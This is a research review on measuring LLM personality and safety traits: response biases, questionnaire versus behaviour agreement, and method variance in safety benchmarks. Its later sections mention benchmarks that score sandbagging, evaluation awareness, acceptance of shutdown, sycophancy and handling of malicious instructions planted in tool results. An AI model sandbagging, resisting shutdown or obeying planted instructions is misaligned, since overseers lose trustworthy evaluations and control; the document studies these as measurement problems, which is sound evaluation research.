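Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral version offered two answers, "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked for a yes or no to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "no" than the neutral version. Braun concludes that the models favour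 the word "no" whatever it implies. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern, and neither did an earlier English test with 176 questions (Tjuatja et al., 2024).

Braun's counts can also be read as showing a bias toward "yes" in four of the five models. The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a forward and reverse pair, so a consistent model's rates of answering "yes" to the two should add up to 100%. In English, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, a total of 130%. Three other models had totals between 120% and 128%, and GPT-4o's was 98%. The extra "no" answers may instead reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where the answer equivalent to "yes" always came first. It would therefore be unwise to correct a set of variants by assuming that they all agree too readily.

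### Self-presentation and balanced scales

Suppose a variant has an average level of neuroticism and no directional bias, but moves every answer half a point toward the more admirable reply. It rates "I worry about things" 2.5 and "I keep my cool" 3.5. The formulas give a bias of zero and a neuroticism score of 2.5, so the variant appears calmer than average. The same habit would raise its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. If variants differ in how far they shift their answers this way, all three traits will correlate even on perfectly balanced scales.

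Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts socially desirable answering as trait variance. Some of the 10–19% of differences between models that they attribute to traits could therefore be self-presentation.

Answering "as an AI" is harder to classify. A model that denies having feelings might disagree with both "I often feel anxious" and "I usually feel calm". The formulas would treat this as a directional bias toward low numbers, even though it comes from the items' content. Balanced keying would cancel it. But if the calm item described conduct instead ("I stay polite under pressure"), the same model might agree with it and receive a very low neuroticism score. Whether balanced keying removes the habit therefore depends on how statements about inner life are divided between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Denial of feelings may explain some of the bias in the personality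 results, but it can hardly explain the bias in lottery choices, which don't involve self-description.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much an instruction to look good can change questionnaire scores. They gave nine models 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered for each persona twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted scores in the desirable direction for every model and trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

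They also tested a forced-choice format, in which the model indicates which of two statements about different traits is more accurate. They paired similarly desirable statements so that neither choice would make a better impression. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The format recovered the personas' known profiles less accurately, although most of the correlations with the true profiles stayed at 0.50 or higher. Some of that loss may come from a shorter test, because the same 60 statements gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

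Forced-choice scoring can distort the correlations between traits. If each choice simply gives a point to one trait instead of another, every respondent gets the same total. A high score on one trait then requires lower scores on others, and the correlations among five equally variable traits must average −0.25, whatever the respondents are like. Okada and colleagues avoided this by fitting a statistical model of how respondents choose between statements. Their experiment also shows how much scores can move when someone asks the model to make a good impression, but it doesn't show how much self-presentation affects the model's ordinary answers.

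### One component in 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues summarised each model's answers to each questionnaire in a single score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the summary scores, and the next accounted for 12.0%. The first component's share of the variance in individual answers could be quite different.

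The researchers interpret the large component partly as experiential self-attribution, meaning how readily a model endorses statements about feelings, sensations and other inner states. To test this, they asked the same models to answer as a typical human would, and the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%. They then built a second score that gave the most weight to the items where variance fell most, and it correlated at 0.864 with the component. Because both are calculated from the same original answers, some of that correlation is automatic.

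Three psychology students also rated items for six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray a person. Across 289 items, those about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable ones tended to correlate negatively. A model that scores high on the component is therefore more likely to report inner states and to say unflattering things about itself. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component.

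Directional bias could be part of the rest. The researchers weighted the items within each questionnaire by how the models' answers varied together, rather than by the official scoring key. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, these weights will reflect agreement, and balanced keying will not prevent this. A general readiness to agree would explain why the items most closely tied to the component include both "I am confused about how I feel" and the flattering "I consider the people I work with to be my friends".

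A preference for high numbers is a less likely explanation. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose published form runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the models saw the options in that order, those that claimed more feelings elsewhere chose lower numbers here, so they were following the meaning of the options.

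### Why the human trait structure does not reappear

Widespread answering habits should also blur traits that psychologists regard as separate. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 244 models from 49 families. It compared how well the content of five Big Five inventories suited language models, and found that items adapted for models could reach an acceptable standard while the original human items did not. Even so, four of the five traits, which correlate only moderately in people, merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

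Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for just 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with the large bias shares that Meyer and colleagues report, because those are shares of the variance between models, not of the total. When models differ so little, even a weak answering habit that they have to different degrees can dominate the correlations between their scores.

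Earlier studies, using other kinds of respondent, had already failed to recover the human structure. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models with answers from 365 people. On a six-trait personality questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. The same analysis gave impossible values for GPT-3.5, including correlations above 1 between traits, and no solution for GPT-4. It could not be run on the newest model, which gave identical answers to some items every time.

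The respondents in that study were repeated runs of a single model at different randomness settings. Their answers differ mostly by chance, so the lack of a trait structure among them is weak evidence about whether traits vary together across different models. Zierahn and colleagues come closer to testing this by treating each model as a respondent, but their models differ in size, maker and training data. Fine-tuned variants of one model are a third population, so researchers would have to examine the structure in those variants before treating the Big Five as five separate traits, or as one.

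### Wording, option order and language

Prompt format can affect correlations even when a questionnaire is balanced. Research on this began with accuracy rather than personality. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning. But sensitivity to format is a method factor, a source of shared method variance, only when it affects some variants more than others and does so consistently across several traits.

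Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open-weight models with 250 random orders of the same questions. The models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Questionnaires rewritten for language models were no more stable than the originals. Asking models to reason before answering usually increased the variation.

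A researcher can average over many question orders and treat the variation as error. With a single fixed order, each variant's reaction to that order stays in its scores, and repeating the test will not reveal it. The same applies to a fixed wording. For the few models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions produced more variation than shuffling them, so reordering alone may miss an important source of variation. Results were somewhat more favourable in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* by Jung, Lutz and colleagues, who found moderate reliability across 17 models when they varied the items and prompts in tests of sexism, racism and morality.

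Language behaves more clearly like a method factor. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. On average, the models scored higher in Chinese on respect for authority, loyalty and dominance, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. The shifts were smallest in GPT-5.4 and larger in DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and both Gemini models. In a single-language study, these model-specific shifts would look like differences in the traits themselves, and they could make respect for authority and dominance appear to rise together.

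Much of each model's profile nevertheless stayed the same when the language changed. A classifier trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other identified the model up to 78% of the time from English to Chinese and 73% in the opposite direction, compared with 11% by chance. Something about the answers is therefore stable, but a classifier could identify a model by a distinctive answering habit just as well as by a trait. Shao and colleagues also compared two versions of the instructions and again found that some models shifted more than others. They collected the two sets of answers about two months apart, so unannounced updates to the models may have contributed to the shifts.

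### A real disposition from post-training?

A component shared by dozens of questionnaires may reflect a real difference between models rather than an artifact. Post-training encourages models to be helpful, calm and considerate, so a model that has taken on more of this character might really differ on many traits at once. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found shifts toward socially desirable traits. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models also scored in this direction, with higher agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower neuroticism and psychopathy. Shao and colleagues attribute a common profile of helpful, self-controlled and non-dominant answers to the way developers train their models.

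A profile that all models share can explain correlations between traits only if post-training has moved some models further toward it than others. The relation with size suggests that it has. If agreeableness and conscientiousness rise together from small models to large ones, the cause may be size or the amount of post-training, both of which may vary little among fine-tuned versions of one model. Even a real correlation across companies' models may therefore not show whether training one trait changes the other.

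The component could also be a real tendency but not the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. A model's willingness to claim feelings may be lasting, but it is still method variance in a measure of neuroticism, because a model can deny feeling anxious and still write anxious, hesitant advice. Tracing this willingness to post-training would not settle whether it reflects the trait, since training can teach a model how to talk about itself without changing much else. Directional bias is harder to defend as a disposition worth measuring, because it depends on the position of the answer options. It is unclear whether post-training causes this bias, because Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models.

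There is separate evidence that models differ in more than their general tendency to rate high or low. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as concreteness, morality and emotional arousal. They divided the variance of the ratings into the rating pattern across words that the models shared, each model's general tendency, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. The shared pattern accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the particular responses for 16.9%. The 16.9% is substantial for most purposes and far above the 0.033% that chance could produce in their simulations.

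A model's particular reactions to words on one property were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 properties than from those of other models. This is evidence that models differ in more than directional bias and noise. It is weaker evidence for traits, because a model that gives very high and very low ratings where others stay near the middle would also appear to have particular reactions to words. An unusual view of which words are exciting is also quite different from a tendency such as caution.

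If the component in questionnaires is a broad disposition, variants that differ on it should also differ when a judge scores their free-form replies, which don't involve endorsing statements or choosing numbers. Finding the component only in questionnaires would suggest that post-training had changed how the variants describe themselves, but there would be no evidence yet of a wider change in behaviour.

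## Whether questionnaires and behaviour agree about the same trait

Reported correlations between a questionnaire and another measure of the same trait range from about zero to 0.90. Much of this spread depends on who the respondents are and how different the two methods are. The highest correlations come from pairs of questionnaires that one model answers under many different prompts. Correlations near zero come from comparing released models' self-descriptions with ratings of their writing.

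### Two questionnaires and 1,250 prompts

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for each of 18 models from two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They recorded the answer option with the highest probability under the model, so repeating a prompt would have added no variation. Instead, they created 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies (one included the line "I like to remodel homes") with five phrasings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale. Each respondent has a score for every trait on both questionnaires. The correlations in each matrix therefore describe differences between prompts within one model.

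To pass, a model needed same-trait correlations of at least 0.60 and an average gap of at least 0.40 between these and the absolute values of its different-trait correlations. Base models failed, with average same-trait correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. Averages for instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. Ten of the 18 models averaged at least 0.60, but only five of them also had a large enough gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a same-trait average of 0.84 and a gap of 0.28, so its different-trait correlations averaged 0.56. Dividing 0.56 by 0.84 suggests that the traits themselves correlate at about 0.67 across its prompts, compared with 0.43 for Flan-PaLM 540B.

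Comparing two questionnaires can't rule out a factor shared by questionnaires in general, and this design made the two overlap further. The researchers put the same biography and instruction before both and used matching wordings of the answer scale for both. If a model gives higher answers when the options run from A to E than when they run from 1 to 5, that tendency affects both sets of scores. It could raise a same-trait correlation above 0.60 even if the trait had no effect on the answers.

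The gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations is better evidence, but the questionnaires may also share a method effect that is specific to one trait. A prompt that leads a model to call itself talkative on one questionnaire will probably lead it to call itself outgoing on the other, though its ordinary replies might be no chattier than before.

Serapio-García and colleagues raised this problem and added a test with generated text. Four models wrote social media posts, and a program that estimates personality from text scored the posts. Questionnaire and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. But the prompts stated the intended level of a trait, using adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" at nine strengths. The result therefore shows that these models can follow an instruction to be extraverted in two formats, but it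 is weak evidence that their default levels of extraversion agree across formats.

Questionnaires can also agree with each other when each respondent is a different model. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) measured two traits in 41 released models. One was willingness to claim distress, flaws and risky ambitions, and the other was a tendency to describe oneself as warm, absorbed and oriented toward meaning. The questionnaire had three forms: one with existing items, one with paraphrases and one with new items on the same themes. Across forms, scores correlated at 0.84 for the same trait and 0.27 for different traits.

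These self-descriptions do not depend on particular sentences. But all three forms are questionnaires, and only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. Two-thirds of any directional bias therefore remains in the scores and could raise both correlations.

### Self-reports, human raters and LLM judges

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared self-reports with ratings of what models write, using 25 models from 17 developers. Earlier comparisons had used human personality traits, so a poor match between self-reports and behaviour could have meant that those traits suit language models badly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half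 of them reverse-keyed, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 of the statements in five groups:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
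- guardedness: caution and refusal
- boldness: original, confident and opinionated answers
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue

The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher.

For the behavioural measure, each model replied five times to 20 everyday requests, four of them chosen for each trait, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these replies. Three LLM judges rated the full set, but no judge rated a model from its own company. Humans and judges used the same five statements, one per trait. The correlations across the 25 models were:

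| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Self-report and humans, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

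Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap. The ratings' reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. The last column shows each correlation divided by its maximum, and four of the five remain near zero. Verbosity is the exception, but its uncorrected correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70.

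Guardedness is the clearest case of disagreement between questionnaires and behaviour, because the human ratings were most reliable for this trait and the judges agreed most closely with the human raters on it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it slightly above average in guardedness.

The gap between 0.09 and 0.51 is slightly exaggerated because humans and judges read replies to the same 20 requests, including some of the same replies, and rated them on the same statements. Their agreement shows that differences between models are visible in the text, but the models might rank differently on new requests. Self-reports agreed little better with measures that needed no rater, such as word counts.

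The correlations also depended on which requests were included. For guardedness, self-reports and human ratings correlated at −0.14 across all 20 requests but at 0.35 on the four chosen for that trait, so the other 16 may have diluted a real relationship. For responsiveness, the same restriction changed the correlation from 0.18 to −0.42. These subsets contain only six to nine ratings per model, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The confidence interval for the average correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so Contreras's evidence against moderate agreement in general is much stronger than the evidence about any one trait.

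Scoring can easily affect such results. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras averaged the items without reversing those where agreement indicated less of the trait. For guardedness, the incorrect scores correlated at −0.42 with the corrected ones. Fixing the error removed a positive correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness.

Two forms of self-report also did not agree. Scores from the rated statements and from the scenario choices, matched by topic, correlated at −0.067 on average. Each scenario score rests on only five items, so noise could account for some of the disagreement. Still, this is far below the 0.84 that Plisiecki and colleagues found when they rewrote the statements. Rewriting barely changed the order of the models, whereas replacing ratings with choices between responses produced an unrelated order.

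### Could one factor explain responsiveness?

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, even though the human and judge ratings correlated at 0.59. Perhaps LLM judgements and LLM self-reports both reflect an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people do not hold. To examine this, Contreras asked whether a single common factor could produce all three correlations.

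Suppose that self-reports correlate with the factor at a, judges' ratings at b and human ratings at c, that none of these is negative, and that the three measures have nothing else in common. Then

self-report and judges = a × b

humans and judges = b × c

self-report and humans = a × c

Multiplying the first two correlations gives a × c × b². Since b² is the share of variance in the judges' ratings that the factor explains, it cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and humans must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two. That product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31 (0.32 using the unrounded correlations), but the observed correlation is 0.18. To fit these correlations, the factor would have to explain about 174% of the variance in the judges' ratings.

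With 25 models, chance could easily produce this violation. When Contreras resampled the models, the 95% interval for the shortfall of 0.14 ran from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so it would take about 60 independent models for the interval around the same shortfall to exclude zero. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave p = 0.04, but this would not be significant after correcting for tests of all five traits.

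The possibility still matters for validation, because a researcher who checked this questionnaire only against LLM judges would find a respectable 0.53 for responsiveness and might conclude that it measures behaviour. Adding more judges would not help if they all share the same idea of a good assistant.

### Why prompted personas agree better

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, obtained much higher agreement with three methods. They had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, treating each persona as a respondent. They described each persona in five ways, ranging from a name with a list of traits to a collection of quotations. Each pairing of a model with a type of description gave one matrix across the 75 personas, for 20 matrices in total.

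Each persona received scores for six traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, from 18 rated statements, 30 scenario choices and 18 open questions. Every scenario option had a fixed score, and an LLM judge scored the open answers. Same-trait correlations averaged 0.73. With six traits, three pairs of methods and 20 matrices, there were 360 tests of Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria:

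| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than different-trait, different-method correlations | 79% |
| Higher than different-trait, same-method correlations | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas based on 100 conversations from each of two public collections of chats. The same-trait average was 0.69 in one collection, where 75% of the tests met all three criteria, and 0.61 in the other, where 63% did. In all three sets of personas, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination was much weaker, meeting the third criterion in only 18% of its tests among the well-known personas.

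Agreement is higher partly because a persona prompt gives all three methods the same information. If the prompt describes a character as rude, the model can use that description when it rates statements, chooses responses and writes answers. For creative imagination, the correlation between questionnaire and scenario scores was 0.91 when the prompt listed the persona's traits and 0.48 to 0.59 when it did not.

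Personas also probably differ from each other more than released models do, since most developers train their models toward a similar helpful manner. Suppose trait variance among default models is 0.1, and all other variance is 0.9 and independent between the two methods. The same-trait correlation is 0.10. If the trait's standard deviation is five times as large among personas, trait variance becomes 2.5 and the correlation rises to 2.5 / 3.4 = 0.74, although neither method has improved.

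Having one model answer for every persona in a matrix also prevents habits that the model has in every role, such as favouring high numbers, from affecting the correlations. When the respondents are different models, such habits vary and can hide agreement about the trait. However, the persona results provide little information about how answering models differ from one another.

The methods were also more alike than those in Contreras's study. Each persona answered the open questions by recounting how it had behaved, which is still self-description, whereas Contreras's raters judged replies to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a response style shared by all three methods may have inflated the agreement.

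A persona can also score consistently across methods without being accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores with an online community's votes on each persona's personality. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt listed the traits, but about 0.30 when the description came from quotations. Questionnaire and scenario scores for the quotation-based personas still correlated at 0.68 to 0.81.

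The study also correlates a single persona's six scores on one method with its six scores on another. These profile correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for the well-known personas. But if nearly everyone scores higher on respectfulness than on emotional volatility, even two different people's profiles can have a high correlation.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from human writing. The study scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, once using word lists and once using an LLM to read the text. Within a post, the two profiles correlated at 0.71 on average. Across posts, the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06. Harry and colleagues attribute the contrast to different calibration, but a correlation ignores differences in average level and spread, so calibration alone could not reduce it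 to 0.06. More likely, the methods agree about the typical profile but hardly at all about which posts depart from it.

The personas of Zhang and colleagues retain some individuality. Matching a scenario profile to the most similar questionnaire profile picked the right persona out of 75 about 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. This signal is real but much weaker than the profile correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 might suggest. The average of 0.73 in the matrices is not misleading in this way, because it compares personas with each other on one trait at a time.

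### Measuring both in one conversation

Agreement can also depend on whether a model still has the questionnaire in its context when its behaviour is measured. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioural tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, conformity to other people's answers (their measure of sycophancy), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model, the respondents were runs under about 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions, so the correlations describe variation within a model, as those of Serapio-García and colleagues do.

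One questionnaire measured the Big Five. The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory on which people's intentions and attitudes toward a specific action predict whether they will do it. Its items asked, for instance, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 in the expected direction. The specific questionnaire did better, but not always when the conversations were separate:

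| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative values for implicit bias mean that runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. A similar reversal sometimes occurs in people trying to suppress a bias.

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Self-reports from the two set-ups correlated at 0.59, so the models described themselves fairly consistently, but their behaviour correlated at −0.02, and at −0.96 for Qwen 235B. Each version of the questionnaire covered one of two policies, and the models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. The same text therefore affected both scores, which is a method effect even though the questionnaire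 and the task look different.

Honest behaviour was more stable, with a correlation of 0.45 between set-ups, and most of its link with self-report remained. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two honesty policies were not opposites and they could not apply one of their checks. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

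Starting a new conversation for each measurement removes this carry-over, but not text that a researcher puts in every prompt, such as a persona description. The description is present for both measurements, just as the questionnaire was in the shared conversation, so it may explain part of the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

A persona prompt does not guarantee agreement, however. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their test in separate conversations with 30 personas of varied backgrounds, occupations and personalities. Self-reports became more stable in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation with behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. A general description of a person may not indicate whether they would conform to a group. The study also measured behaviour through performance in a task,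 which is less like a questionnaire than an account of one's own past behaviour is.

### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement may just mean that one of the methods is bad. Contreras's questionnaire is too reliable for noise to explain the disagreement, so if it is at fault, it must be measuring something other than the intended trait. Comparison with a third method can help show which method is at fault. Human and judge ratings of guardedness agree with each other and neither agrees with self-report, which suggests that the questionnaire is the problem. The same reasoning is less safe for responsiveness, where judge ratings and self-reports might agree with each other, and not with human ratings, only because they share a bias.

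Another possibility is that each method measures a different trait. A model's self-described caution and the caution in its advice may be equally stable but unrelated. Plisiecki and colleagues found evidence that self-description has its own causes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim distress agreed with distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when playing a human. The quarter most willing to claim it hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The first group could readily claim distress when playing a human, so the two groups differ in how they talk about themselves. If fine-tuning changed only self-described caution or only the caution in a model's advice, a researcher would need to treat the two as separate traits.

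There may also be no stable trait to measure. If sycophantic behaviour in one context is unrelated to sycophantic behaviour in another, no questionnaire could predict both. Researchers can test this without a questionnaire by measuring the behaviour in two contexts. Sycophancy failed this test in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, at least when one context included the questionnaire. A narrower trait, such as giving in to a group when no policy has been mentioned, might still be stable.

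Fine-tuned variants of one model fall between default models and personas. Training can create large differences in the targeted trait, as a persona prompt does, while differences in the other traits remain small. Good agreement about the targeted trait therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement about spillover into other traits. A single variant can even make two methods appear to agree. Suppose that 23 of 24 variants have unrelated scores on the two methods, and the one trained on the trait scores five standard deviations above the rest on both. The expected same-trait correlation is about 0.51, although the methods agree only on which variant was trained on the trait.

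Low agreement also makes it hard to estimate how traits are related from an MTMM matrix, because estimating the true correlation between two traits involves dividing the different-trait, different-method correlation by the same-trait correlation. If these are 0.05 and 0.09, the estimate is 0.56. If the same-trait correlation is really 0.18, the upper end of Contreras's interval for the average, the estimate falls to 0.28, and as the same-trait correlation approaches zero the estimate grows without limit. A researcher with such data could not tell whether caution and sycophancy are closely related or hardly related, and would need to replace the questionnaire with a second behavioural method.

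## Task and scoring format in safety benchmarks

Behavioural tests don't rely on self-description as questionnaires do, but their task formats and scoring procedures can also produce shared method variance. Most behavioural evidence about safety comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Two recent studies of benchmarks seem to contradict each other. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 37 behaviours with a single procedure and found that models that did well on one usually did well on the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks from many sources and found that even those for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Shared method variance could explain both results, but other explanations also fit.

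### One procedure and 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios that pressure the model to behave badly. In one, a simulated user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses 90 dollars on every customer, then cites past fundraising success when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5, the main judge, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against criteria specific to the scenario. Each scenario tests one of 37 behaviours, such as resisting sycophancy, protecting privacy or accepting shutdown, and a model's score for each behaviour is its average over the scenarios that test it.

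Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the mean was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, about eight times as much as the second. Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 and treat the agreement between these figures as a sign that the factor is robust. But the figures are largely one fact in three forms. If every pair of behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, then

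share of the first component = (1 + 36 × 0.54) / 37 = 0.55

alpha = (37 × 0.54) / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98

A method effect that raised the mean correlation would therefore raise the other two figures as well.

All 666 correlations are between different traits measured by the same method. Without a second method to separate trait variance from method variance, very different mixtures of the two could explain them. For example, an observed correlation of 0.54 could come from behaviours that truly correlate at 0.90, if each score had 60% trait variance and no method variance. It could also come from behaviours that truly correlate at 0.35, if each score had 40% trait variance and 40% method variance.

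Self-preservation was the one exception to the general factor, correlating at −0.113 with the first component. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a tension in which models with better overall alignment show less self-preserving behaviour. However, their rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so the negative sign would mean that models with better scores elsewhere were slightly less accepting of shutdown. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, which is compatible with either reading or with no relationship.

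The format may also have set self-preservation apart. The paper's example item is a direct question about whether the model would want its kill switch removed, which is closer to a questionnaire item than to a conversation under pressure. If most of the items are like this, self-preservation was measured by a different method from the behaviours it fails to correlate with. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and evaluation awareness also correlated weakly with the component, at 0.232 and 0.365, but most models scored near the maximum on both, which leaves little variation to correlate.

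An ordinary halo effect is unlikely because the judge never scored two behaviours from the same conversation. It could still have preferred some models' general manner in every conversation. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with human ratings of 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. On about 450 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. All three judges rated Claude models 0.34 to 0.39 points above the others, so there is little sign that the Claude judge favoured its own family.

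These checks concern single conversations, but the general factor depends on each model's average over many. Averaging removes random disagreement between judges but leaves any shared preference for a model's style. People and the judge also seldom picked out the same failings in a conversation, even when they gave it similar scores (agreement on failings was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Benchmarks with the same label

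Benchmark developers usually choose a concept and a method together, which rules out a full multitrait-multimethod design. Desai and colleagues adapted the design by giving benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They ranked 53 models on each benchmark and correlated every pair of rankings. They treated correlations between benchmarks with the same label as same-trait correlations and the rest as different-trait correlations.

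They first removed four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely above the median, and four on which scores depended on following an output format. The prompts in one of the latter specified a one-word answer, although 52 of its 1,000 items required a two-word route such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, same-label correlations averaged 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. An analysis of single items gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues predicted each model's success on held-out items, using either one underlying ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the probability that a success received a higher prediction than a failure.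 Using separate abilities raised this probability by 0.032 for same-label safety pairs, compared with 0.012 for same-label capability pairs.

Other comparisons have also found weak agreement between benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks for agents (models that can act through software tools). Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes similar disagreement for small models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. They did not expect agreement, since the models had to recognise unsafe behaviour in a record of another agent's actions in one benchmark, deal with malicious instructions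 planted in tool results in the second, and respond to requests for harmful tasks in the third.

The bias benchmarks come closest to properly crossing traits with methods, because several score gender and race separately. If gender bias and racial bias are distinct traits that each benchmark measures well, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations within a benchmark on average 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks for the same group.

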